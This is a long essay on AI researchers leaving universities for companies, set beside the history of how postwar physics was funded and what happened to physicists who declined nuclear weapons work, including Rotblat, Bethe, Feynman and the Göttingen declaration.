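There is no official register of professors who move to companies, so Gofman and Jin (2024) had to build their own list for *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They searched LinkedIn by hand and added the affiliations that authors gave in Scopus, a database of publications (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). An early version of their results, in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), listed 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year.

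Gofman and Jin studied how the departures affected students by looking at AI start-ups, which are easy to count and depend on what the founders know. The early version of their paper covered 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 start-ups. Students from universities that had lost AI professors founded fewer AI companies and raised less money. The effect was largest when a tenured professor had left four to six years before the student graduated, roughly when a doctoral student would have started.

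Gofman and Jin tested whether other problems at the university or in its city could explain the results, and thought this unlikely. They thought the best explanation was that the founders had learned less about AI. According to an interview on Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, there was no measurable effect on start-ups where the university had hired a replacement with similar credentials. The harm seems to come from posts that stay empty or go to weaker candidates.

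*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and covers researchers of every rank. It matched people who published AI papers with US Census employment records and followed about 42,000 researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academic AI researchers who left in a given year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

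If the yearly rate stayed at 3.4% for ten years and nobody came back, 29% of the original group would have left. At 2.2%, it would be 20%.

These rates aren't comparable with Gofman and Jin's count, because Akcigit and colleagues include doctoral students and postdocs who have published a paper, many of whom never meant to stay at a university, and count every employer outside higher education as industry. Researchers over 45 who left were much less likely than younger ones to join the information sector, and tended to go into health care instead. Among researchers under 40, the growth after 2017 came from moves to large, long-established companies. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for newer and smaller firms stayed flat.

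### Who goes, and what they publish afterwards

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues used the affiliations on published papers to track researchers' moves to companies. Using survival analysis, they estimated how likely a researcher was to leave in a given year if they hadn't left already. Researchers were more likely to leave if they worked on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, or if their papers had more citations. Many of the moves were from elite universities to technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

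A 2025 follow-up by Jurowetzki and others, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 paper, probably this one, as finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to join industry the next year than those ten years in with average citations. That figure compares two extremes, so most pairs of researchers would differ far less.

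The first of these studies found that people who moved got more citations at first, but the gain faded the longer they stayed. The second found that their work became less novel and had less impact. That study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of this literature.

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia with similar people who changed jobs within it, so that both groups had shown they were willing to move. Those who left wrote 65% fewer papers a year and received 530% more patents. They evidently kept doing research, but in a form less useful to outsiders.

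By contrast, a 2024 study listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Both findings can be true, because the 2024 study compared company teams with other teams, while Jurowetzki and colleagues compared researchers' work with their own earlier work. Companies hire people who were already highly cited and give them far more compute, so their teams could outperform university teams even if each recruit became less original.

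Company jobs can also add research that wouldn't otherwise exist. Akcigit and colleagues' data include about 7,500 AI researchers in industry for 2001–2010 and 18,000 for 2011–2021, and universities could never have hired all of the newcomers. The public may not see all of their work, though. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of industry-funded papers at top AI venues has fallen by 14% since 2020, possibly because companies publish more through their own channels.

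### Between leaving and staying

Many academics have some connection to a company without having left for one. There are four common arrangements:

- In a joint appointment, a professor works for a company and a university at the same time. Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time work at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory, but kept his chair.
- A professor on leave works full-time at a company while the university holds the post open, usually for a year or two. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud.
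- Companies pay for research on campus. Google, for example, works with the University of Chicago on trustworthy AI.
- Some doctoral students work at a company while studying. Michael Parekh's newsletter quotes a press report that Meta has offered students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv a place in its laboratory alongside a doctorate at a local university. Some of the people who wrote the first paper on Meta's Llama models came through this programme.

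Professors disagree about whether joint appointments are becoming rarer. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that they are, because companies now offer millions of dollars for full-time work. Others she interviewed had seen no change. Part-time work for companies seems to be growing overall, since Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs provide a rising share of academic AI researchers' income. The real share is probably higher, because the payroll records they used omit consulting fees.

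Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* reports that Gofman's follow-up work found worse outcomes for students when a professor kept a university affiliation than when the professor left completely. One reason was that the professor was distracted from teaching. Another likely reason is that a university can't fill a post that someone still holds.

These arrangements make it much easier to refuse. A professor on leave who comes to dislike the company's work can go back to a salary, an office and students, but a doctoral student who dropped out to take the job can't easily go back. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told Sternlicht that a star student had dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

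But part-time company jobs also make academics less independent. A professor who works two days a week at Google is unlikely to tell a student that working there is shameful.

### How the movement feeds itself

Each departure makes the next one a little more likely, partly because doctoral students learn from their supervisors what a good career looks like. If a department's only expert on training large models works half the week at a company, a student writing a thesis on that subject will probably have that person as a supervisor, an examiner and a reference. The student may never work closely with anyone who turned such a job down.

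University careers also lose prestige as the best-known work moves elsewhere. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how disorienting it was for universities when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for research done inside a company. The chance of winning such a prize has long been one of the things a university could offer instead of money.

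Peers may matter most when a graduate decides whether to refuse company work. Of every 20 new AI doctoral graduates in 2010, about ten went into industry and nine into academia, compared with thirteen and seven in 2024. A graduate who thinks company work is wrong therefore has fewer friends who would agree, and more who would take her view as personal criticism. She is also likely to be closer in age to researchers in industry. In Akcigit and colleagues' latest data, their median age was 37, compared with 42 for academics.

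An academic's disapproval also carries a different weight from an employee's, because an academic with tenure can criticise a company's work without risking a job and unvested stock, as an employee would. Chesterman and Loy use the term "academic authority" for universities' ability to judge knowledge independently of political or commercial power. That ability depends on people outside the companies who know enough to judge. Bari argues that university laboratories are also among the few places still exploring alternatives to the methods that companies use.

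Jurowetzki and colleagues cite the biochemist Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. Berg argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions should raise concerns about a new technology with the public as early as possible, because it is too late once company scientists dominate the field. By the measure Akcigit and colleagues use, company scientists dominated AI in the United States well before ChatGPT was released.

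This may be too pessimistic. Academics still write most AI papers, so they have a large say in what the field respects. Industry's share rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly two decades. Company staff also criticise their own industry, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter did, but a norm against taking company jobs would probably have to start with people who don't hold them.

### People who come back, and people with nowhere to stay

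Some researchers later leave industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who left academia were still in industry within five years, which suggests that up to three in ten had gone back or left the field. Li returned to Stanford in 2018 and helped to found Stanford HAI, which publishes the figures on doctoral graduates above. She later co-founded an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, who joined Google from the University of Toronto in 2013, left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His warnings probably carried more weight because he had spent ten years at Google, and a norm against ever joining a company would have kept him from working there.

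Some people stay in universities from the start because of ethical objections. Luís Amaral, a professor at Northwestern University, told Sternlicht that he is "really concerned" about companies overselling their models and about the damage to society and the environment. Like the others she interviewed, he already had a university post.

Getting a university research post may be harder now. Allen and Taufer report that in the 2025 fiscal year the US National Science Foundation, a main public funder of computing research, awarded about 20% fewer new grants, even though its total funding held steady. The share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A separate programme for early-career computing researchers is inactive. Grants pay for many postdoctoral posts and doctoral students, so a cut like this pushes people out of universities regardless of what companies offer.

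Federal funding cuts have hurt AI less than most subjects. Johns Hopkins University lost $800 million in federal funding in 2025 and cut 2,000 jobs, according to Sternlicht, but is still spending $2 billion on a data science and AI institute with more than 100 new professors. Hundreds of people applied for the posts. US immigration policy may matter as much as the science budget, because 55% of doctoral graduates in AI software fields are not US residents. Stanford HAI expects their numbers to fall as the government revokes student visas.

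Academia's share of new computing graduates fell in 2025, when grants also dropped, but nobody has shown that the drop in grants caused the fall. If it did, some of the graduates who joined companies that year had no academic offer. The pay gap understates what refusing would have cost them, because it applies only to people who can get a university job.

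## How was physics paid for after 1945?

In the United States, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, paid for almost all university physics research. Much of that research did not require weapons work. In principle, a physicist could decline weapons work and still have a university post, research money and the use of the best equipment.

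### Where the money came from

In 1941 American universities and other nonprofit institutions paid for about half of the research they carried out. By 1952 they were spending four times as much of their own money on research, but it covered only about a fifth of the cost. These figures come from Seltzer and Cain, in *Employment Outlook for Physicists*, a guide that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prepared in 1953 for people choosing a career. Most of the new money for physics came from Washington:

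- The Office of Naval Research had authority from 1946 to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research", as the activist magazine Science for the People later quoted. Physics Today's *Cold war science* puts the nonmilitary share of its research spending at half, most of it at universities.
- The AEC, a civilian agency in name, took over the wartime bomb project in 1947. It also paid for nuclear and particle physics.
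- The Army and the Air Force had their own laboratories and research contracts.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF), a fully civilian agency, began in 1950.

The historian Paul Forman calculated that defence agencies, counting the Atomic Energy Commission as one, provided 96% of the money for basic physics at universities in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to a lecture at MIT (Kaiser, 2020). The share did not fall after the National Science Foundation was created because defence money was growing so fast. Forman found that funding for basic physics grew 25-fold over the 15 years starting just before the war, or about 24% a year.

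These percentages are hard to reconcile with universities paying a fifth of their own research costs. Either physics depended on defence money far more than other subjects did, or Forman left out what universities spent from their own funds.

The Atomic Energy Commission's physics research programme cost about $17 million a year, less than 1% of the $2.24 billion the government spent on all research and development in 1952.

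### Military money without a weapons task

An agency signed a contract with a university, which spent the money on equipment and student wages and didn't have to deliver a weapon. On paper, this separated basic physics from weapons work, since basic research didn't aim at a particular device or mission.

The AEC paid for nearly all the large particle accelerators on these terms. The bevatron at Berkeley, for a time the largest in the world, filled a building the size of a factory. Physicists used such machines to smash nuclear particles together and found so many new ones that by the early 1950s they joked about discovering one every month.

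Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) says that the Defense Department's funding of campus research underwrote the education of nearly all physics graduate students. Seltzer and Cain cite a count of 4,971 such students in 1951, of whom only 1,180 were research assistants, so "nearly all" presumably includes students who used equipment or worked in groups that defence money supported.

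The AEC itself employed few physicists. Universities or large companies ran its seven main research centres under contract. The University of California ran both the accelerator laboratory at Berkeley and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, so two physicists could have the same employer and funding source while only one worked on bombs.

Even inside Los Alamos, some people did ordinary physics. In a book review for Inference, a physicist recalls that when he arrived there, no one told him what to do. He and a colleague solved an unrelated problem, and the head of the theoretical division suggested circulating the result to show that the laboratory could do physics unrelated to weapons.

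Professors also did defence work during the summer. Holbrow's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* describes groups of a few dozen leading scientists, mainly physicists, who spent two or three months on a major defence problem. Refusing meant turning down a summer's work and whatever fee came with it.

How much a physicist gave up by refusing therefore depended on what they objected to. Someone who objected only to designing bombs could keep a Navy contract, but someone who objected to all defence money had to make do with the remaining 2% to 4% of funding. A theorist might manage on a professor's salary, but an experimenter who needed an accelerator could not. A handful of scientists switched to fields such as biology and medicine after Hiroshima, but most physicists and chemists rejected that course (Bridger, 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*).

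### Did the money leave physics free?

Historians agree about who paid for physics after 1945, but disagree about whether physicists who took the money were still choosing their own research. Forman argued in 1987 that national security had become the basis of physical research in the United States, and that it changed what physicists studied even when nobody gave them orders. On this view, a physicist who turned down Los Alamos but kept a Navy contract was still doing research shaped by national security, even if he thought he had avoided it.

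Daniel Kevles gave a more favourable account three years later in *Cold war and hot physics*. He also describes defence agencies as the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, and he thinks the Korean War raised their spending permanently. But he concludes that physics flourished and became more diverse with their funding. Particle physics grew, as did branches with direct military uses, such as microelectronics.

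Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different branches of physics. Forman mainly studied quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, where military uses were obvious. A later example in Physics Today supports him. In the early 1960s, the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, a new field whose founders combined secret research for government contractors with open research at leading universities. Particle physics better supports Kevles, since nobody could build a weapon from most of the new particles.

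But the government may have had a military reason to pay for particle physics as well, because it wanted physicists on hand. Henry Smyth, a physicist who sat on the AEC, called scientific manpower a "war commodity" in speeches that Kaiser quotes, and said the country should stockpile and ration it as it had rubber and tin. An agency with this aim can leave students free to choose their topics, provided they become physicists it can call on in a war.

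Later historians have mostly avoided saying that the money decided the results. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *Introduction*, note that research sometimes disappointed its patrons. One military-funded study of Soviet refugees concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and popular than American leaders wanted to believe. The study was social science, so it's weak evidence about physics. It also doesn't address Forman's complaint, which was about the questions researchers asked rather than their conclusions.

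There is no comparison case to settle the dispute, because no other patron offered American physicists as much money. The money very likely influenced which branches of physics grew fastest. It's much harder to show that an individual physicist who wanted to avoid weapons had to work on a topic he would not have chosen.

### Jobs for people who said no

Physicists were scarce. Throughout the 1950s and into the mid-1960s, more employers than applicants registered with the American Institute of Physics's placement service, according to Kaiser. Seltzer and Cain reported a shortage in 1953, with nuclear physics among the worst affected specialties and people with advanced degrees the hardest to recruit. A nuclear physicist who turned down one job could probably find another quickly.

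The shortage persisted even though universities were rapidly producing more physicists. Before the war, the number of new American physics doctorates doubled about every 13 years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field. Some of this growth was recovery from the war, which had emptied the graduate schools. Seltzer and Cain give 148 doctorates for 1940 and an estimated 525 for 1952, a doubling about every six and a half years, which is still twice the prewar pace.

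Growth then paused. President Eisenhower cut military research spending in 1953, and the number of new doctorates stayed between 500 and 600 a year for the rest of the decade, according to a history published by Optica, the optics society. Boston University closed an optics laboratory. Defence cuts could therefore threaten the jobs of physicists who did not work on weapons.

Funding returned after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. American officials and journalists had been repeating the claim that the Soviets were training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. They ignored the warnings of the researchers whose figures they used, and in physics those figures showed the United States ahead by two to one. Congress nonetheless passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958. The act funded about 1,750 new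 graduate fellowships a year, when the country was producing about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences.

Several things made it harder to refuse than the shortage suggests:

- Defence caused much of the shortage, so many of the vacancies were in defence work. The Defense Department provided a third of all research money in American industry in the 1950s, by Physics Today's account.
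- Universities weren't expanding at first. Student numbers fell by about 15% between 1949 and 1951, and Seltzer and Cain expected academic employment of physicists to stay level for several years. Industry was the easier place to go. The number of physicists in its research laboratories had risen from 797 in 1938 to 2,969 in 1950.
- Many employers would consider only some applicants. Kaiser found an advertisement for a physics instructor at the US Naval Academy that told people not to apply unless they were white, male and American. Notes on candidates for posts at Berkeley in 1950 dwelt on whether they looked Jewish. Women's share of undergraduate physics degrees fell from about 16% before the war to 4% after it. People whom most employers rejected risked more by giving up a job they had.

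During the Korean War, until mid-1953, the government let all qualified graduate students postpone military service. A young man could stay out of the army by studying physics, without agreeing to do weapons work.

The shortage of physicists ended in the late 1960s. By 1968 there were nearly four job seekers for each advertised post, and in 1971 there were 1,053 people for 53 jobs. The physicists who refused in the 1950s were lucky to have done so during the shortage.

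### What physicists earned

The best figures on pay come from a 1951 survey of members of the American Institute of Physics and related societies. Sharp and Wood, in *Earnings of Physicists, 1951*, analysed it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These are the median yearly incomes of physicists with doctorates, along with how many times the university figure each of the others comes to:

| Age | University | Government | Industry | Government ratio | Industry ratio |
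|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $6,400 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30 to 34 | $5,800 | $6,700 | $6,900 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 35 to 39 | $6,600 | $8,300 | $8,600 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 40 to 44 | $7,700 | $8,100 | $9,300 | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| 45 to 49 | $7,300 | $9,300 | $11,100 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 50 to 54 | $7,500 | $8,600 | $12,200 | 1.15 | 1.63 |

A typical physicist with a doctorate who left government for a university would have given up about $1,600 a year (roughly $20,000 in today's money), a fifth of his income. If he went to a company instead, he would probably have lost nothing. Older men in industry earned much more than professors, but professors gave up that money by working at a university, whether or not they objected to weapons.

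The survey probably exaggerates the advantage of government work. Only 821 federal physicists gave their incomes, and they tended to hold senior posts. A separate count of all 3,067 federal physicists found an average salary of $5,300, less than the $5,600 median income of university physicists, though many of the federal staff had only a first degree. The survey's income figures also include consulting fees and pay for summer teaching, which professors relied on more than civil servants did.

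Salaries without those extras show a larger gap. *Employment, Education, and Earnings of American Men of Science* (Shapiro and Wood, 1951) gives 1948 median salaries for scientists with doctorates, across all subjects: $4,860 at universities, $6,280 in government and $7,070 in industry. The government median was 1.29 times the university median, and the industry median was 1.45 times. Some of that gap comes from differences in pay between subjects, because well-paid chemists and engineers often worked in industry, while biologists, the worst paid, lowered the university median.

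None of these figures covers the weapons laboratories separately. Universities or companies ran the AEC's centres, so a survey that sorted people by employer could have counted bomb designers under any of the headings. If it counted some of them under universities, and they earned more than professors, the real pay gap between a laboratory and a campus was wider than the table shows.

Federal physicists' pay can't have been enormous, because the law fixed it by grade. In June 1951 the highest-paid federal physicist, the only one in grade 17, earned at most $13,000, about twice the median for a university physicist with a doctorate. Universities also had fairly rigid salary ceilings. Neither they nor the government had shares to give, so weapons staff received no equity. A physicist who resigned from Los Alamos lost his future salary and perhaps some pension rights, but he had no unvested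 stock to forfeit. Loyalty investigations could also threaten a physicist's livelihood, whatever he earned.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

The number of physics doctorates rose quickly just after the war but did not surge again after Sputnik. Kaiser found that in the decade after Sputnik it grew at exactly the same rate as the number of doctorates in all subjects together. British universities received most of their money as block grants from the government, so a physicist's salary there seldom depended on a defence contract. British physicists who refused weapons work therefore needed military money less than Americans did, but they probably had fewer offers to choose from.

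The Soviet Union came closest to the American pattern of growth. The number of new physicists entering work there rose by an average of 10.7% a year between 1951 and 1974, more than one and a half times the rate for scientists as a whole. But the state employed practically all of them, so a physicist who turned down the bomb programme had to ask the same government for another job. An American who turned down Los Alamos could go to a private employer, such as a telephone company.

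## What happened to physicists who declined nuclear weapons work?

Most of the famous physicists who declined kept or found university posts, and several later won Nobel Prizes or ran large laboratories. Some gave up a line of research or a say in government policy, but few lost their livelihood. People who campaigned against the bomb, or whom the security services distrusted, often lost more than those who quietly declined to work on it.

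### Refusing during the war

A few scientists refused before anyone had built a bomb. Lise Meitner, who had helped to discover nuclear fission, was a refugee in Stockholm when the British asked her to join their team at Los Alamos. She replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb," according to *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011), a magazine article that draws on biographies. She had little equipment and few assistants in Stockholm, so she probably turned down better working conditions.

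Franco Rasetti, a colleague of the physicist Enrico Fermi in Rome, moved to Laval University in Quebec and told his old friends that he objected to using nuclear research for war. After the war he went to Johns Hopkins University and became an expert on fossils and Alpine flowers. Max Born, a refugee in Edinburgh, refused to join the British project and advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to do the same. Fuchs joined anyway and passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

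Meitner, Rasetti and Born could refuse and keep their jobs because they were outside the project. But Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944 because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. In March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When his superior, James Chadwick, told him in October that the Germans were not working on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave.

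When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there responded with a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat says that agents had been following him for months, so their suspicion began before he asked to leave. He had broken a security rule by meeting a woman in Santa Fe, but he could show that much of the file was made up. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him to hide his reason for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York.

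Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, more than four months before Germany surrendered. Some later accounts get the order wrong. Physics World's *Joseph Rotblat dies* dates his resignation to after the surrender, and Gronlund's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (2023) puts his departure after Germany's defeat.

None of Rotblat's colleagues followed him in leaving the project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that their most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. The order to keep quiet probably mattered too, since it kept his colleagues from learning that anyone had left on principle. Robert R. Wilson, who headed a research division at Los Alamos, said in the documentary *The Day After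 Trinity* that leaving hadn't been in the air and that he knew of nobody who had done it.

### People who changed field

Rotblat chose to give up more a few years later. He had returned to Liverpool University and stayed in nuclear physics, and he won a large government grant for a new accelerator, according to CERN Courier. He was also starting to use radioactivity in medicine. In 1949 he applied for the advertised chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London.

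*Breaking boundaries* (Banks, 2022) dates Rotblat's move to 1949, but the obituary *Joseph Rotblat* (Calogero and Hinde, 2006) gives 1950 as the year he became professor there. The gap between applying and starting probably explains the difference. Chadwick tried hard to dissuade him because he thought the move would be a great loss to nuclear physics (Finney, *Joseph Rotblat*). Rotblat had chosen the site of the Liverpool accelerator, which began work in 1954, after he had left.

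Rotblat wanted to decide for himself how people would use his work, and he became an authority on what radiation does to the human body. He also campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. His knighthood and his election to the Royal Society came only after he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His campaigning seems a more likely reason for the delay than his leaving Los Alamos, because Calogero and Hinde describe him as opposed to the establishment for most of his life.

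Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, also moved to biology. He had urged the United States to start work on the bomb, then petitioned in 1945 against using it on Japan. After the war he took a post at the University of Chicago that covered biology and the social sciences. With Aaron Novick he invented the chemostat, a device for growing bacteria at a steady rate.

Maurice Wilkins worked on separating uranium in California during the war. He then moved to biophysics, first at St Andrews and later at King's College London, where his X-ray studies of DNA earned him a share of the 1962 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

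It's hard to say how far conscience drove either man's move to biology. Szilard had thought about switching before anyone discovered fission, and Wilkins found biology exciting. Both switched just as physicists' methods were becoming useful there. Someone who left nuclear physics for a less lively subject would have given up more.

### People who stayed in their field

Wilson decided after the war to do no more weapons work, but he still accepted military money. At Cornell University he built accelerators, the first with Navy funds. In 1967 he became the first director of the laboratory near Chicago now called Fermilab, which the AEC paid for. When a senator asked him in 1969 what its accelerator would do for national defence, he answered that it had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to help make it worth defending".

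Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), refused a much wider range of work. During the war he had worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that guns could hit them. When a Boeing researcher asked for a copy of a wartime report, Wiener refused and published his letter of refusal in the Atlantic Monthly in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He said he would not publish work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He also withdrew from a Navy-sponsored computing conference.

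MIT did a great deal of military research but kept Wiener as a professor, and he received the National Medal of Science shortly before he died in 1964. He was already eminent and did not need a laboratory.

### Recruiting for the hydrogen bomb

The largest test of refusal came in 1950. On 31 January President Truman announced that the United States would try to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed for it since the war, called on his colleagues to return to the weapons laboratories. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, used letters and cables from the time to reconstruct how they responded. Here are some of the people he and his allies wanted:

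| Physicist | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| John Wheeler, Princeton | Hesitated, then came in 1950 | Set up a second bomb group at Princeton in 1951 |
| Lothar Nordheim, Duke | Came | Took two years off from his university post |
| Hans Bethe, Cornell | Refused in February 1950 | Began consulting that summer |
| Enrico Fermi, Chicago | Had called the bomb "an evil thing" in 1949 | Became a consultant |
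| Julian Schwinger, Harvard | Would not come "as things stand now" | No sign that he joined |
| Richard Feynman, Cornell, later Caltech | "Pretty definitely 'no'" | Refused Wheeler again in 1951 |

Bethe had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war. On 14 February 1950 he told Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, that developing the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong and unwise, and that he would not even discuss it. He added that he might change his mind if war broke out. The Korean War began in June, and he started consulting that summer.

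In a 1954 essay, *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, Bethe (1982) explains that he was hoping to prove the bomb impossible, which would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer. He had lost this hope by the spring of 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that looked as if it would work. Bethe also thought the Soviet Union might build one. He helped at Los Alamos in early 1952, when the theoretical design ran into difficulties. His complete refusal had lasted about five months.

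In March 1951 Wheeler, one of the recruiters, pressed his former student Feynman to work on the bomb instead of spending a year in Brazil as planned. He put the chance of war by September at 40% or more, and mocked the "hair-shirt philosophy" of physicists who would help the military with anything except nuclear physics. Feynman declined. Refusing doesn't seem to have hurt his career or Schwinger's, and the two shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics with Sin-Itiro Tomonaga.

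Many physicists also stayed away for ordinary reasons. Kenneth Ford, who joined the H-bomb program at 24, recalls in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) that few older physicists wanted to return to weapons work. Some felt they had done their bit in the war, some preferred teaching and research, and some thought the bomb unimportant or odious. Kirtley Mather, a Harvard geologist, said in 1950 that some scientists had informally vowed not to do research meant for destruction (*Prof. Kirtley F. Mather, February 19, 1950*), but nobody counted them.

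Bradbury complained that senior physicists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and Bethe showed no enthusiasm and influenced others. He thought Schwinger might come if James Conant, Harvard's president and an adviser to the AEC, told him it would be appropriate. Teller told a congressional aide that a man like Conant or Oppenheimer could do a great deal informally to help or hurt recruiting. The advisers' known dislike of the project apparently made it less attractive, even though they hadn't asked anyone to refuse.

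The project made do with younger people. By Ford's account, only three senior physicists, Teller, Wheeler and Nordheim, joined full-time. The rest were Los Alamos staff, a few consultants and newcomers in their twenties. In a 1952 photograph of the Princeton group, only Wheeler and the mathematician Solomon Bochner were over 30. Ford has never regretted joining, but the Vietnam War changed his view of his country, and in the mid-1960s he gave up weapons work and all secret research. He stayed in physics and later ran the American Institute of Physics.

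### Did the refusals slow the bomb?

The refusals probably delayed the hydrogen bomb by months at most. Wheeler wrote in 1951 that he was dismayed at how few theorists were at work, and Teller complained in 1952 that progress had been much too slow. Both blamed a lack of people, but Bethe blamed the design. In 1950 Ulam showed that Teller's original design needed an extraordinarily large amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that was very expensive to make. Bethe argued that more theorists would have put more effort into a bomb that would not work. He also pointed out that the theoretical division grew from 22 to 35 scientists in 1950, despite the refusals.

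Bethe had reasons to argue this way, since he was answering a book that blamed Los Alamos for delay and was himself one of those who had refused. But *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a history of the project, also lists computing and nuclear materials among the critical problems. Calculations for the original design had to wait for computers that didn't arrive until 1952.

The weak point in Bethe's argument is that Ulam checked the design on his own initiative, with one assistant. Another theorist as good as Feynman might have found the flaw sooner or thought of the design that replaced it, though nobody can know. The refusals of 1950 may have slowed the work, but enough people remained to build the first device, which exploded less than twenty months after Teller and Ulam published their idea inside the laboratory in March 1951.

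### Attempts to make refusal respectable

Most of these people refused alone, but in 1949 a group of pacifist scientists and engineers founded the Society for Social Responsibility in Science in Pennsylvania. Its leading figure was Victor Paschkis, a Quaker engineer at Columbia University. Members promised to consider the foreseeable results of their work and avoid whatever they judged destructive, so each member decided which work to refuse.

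The society also helped people who wanted to leave military work find civilian jobs. Albert Einstein joined and wrote in 1950 that people who get into difficulty by following their conscience need one another's help. Only a small minority of American scientists became members. The job service probably mattered most to industrial engineers, since professors could usually refuse a weapons task without having to find a new employer.

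In the Göttingen declaration of April 1957, eighteen leading West German nuclear scientists, including Max Born, Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, said that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. They were responding to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, who wanted nuclear weapons for his army and had compared the smaller ones to improved artillery. The scientists replied that each of these smaller weapons could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb.

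The eighteen lost very little by refusing. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so nobody was offering them a job in a bomb programme. They risked the government's anger, but Adenauer received some of them within days and they kept their posts. He won the election that September by a wide margin, and in 1958 parliament voted to give the army weapons that could carry American nuclear warheads. The declaration did make it respectable, even conservative, for a German physicist to refuse.

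A later American pledge got many more signatures because it required less of signers. In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, began offering grants to universities. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge neither to seek nor to accept the money, and by May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed it. Most of them were giving up grants they had never had. Gronlund, who worked on the boycott, thinks it helped to damage the programme politically.

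### Who was punished, and for what

The security services suspected so many scientists that refusal to do weapons work cannot explain the suspicion. Schneir and Schneir's *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* lists eminent scientists whom the FBI treated as suspects, including Bethe and Feynman but also Teller, Ulam and Luis Alvarez, who all worked on the hydrogen bomb or argued for it. Suspicion grew after Fuchs confessed to spying in early 1950. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, expected the confession to make physicists careful about what they said in public. Scientists who advocated arms control agreements with the Soviet Union then came under heavy surveillance, according to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024).

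The penalties fell mainly on people's politics and public statements:

- **Loyalty oaths.** In 1950 the University of California dismissed 31 academics for refusing to sign an anti-communist oath, though it accused none of them of being communists. One was the physicist Gian-Carlo Wick, who soon found a post in Pittsburgh. A court ordered the university to take them back in 1952.
- **Clearances.** A professor without access to secret information could still teach and do open research, but an industrial scientist might lose his job. Edward Condon, a physicist who had run the National Bureau of Standards, left his post as research director at Corning Glass Works after the government withdrew his clearance in 1954. He later returned to university work.
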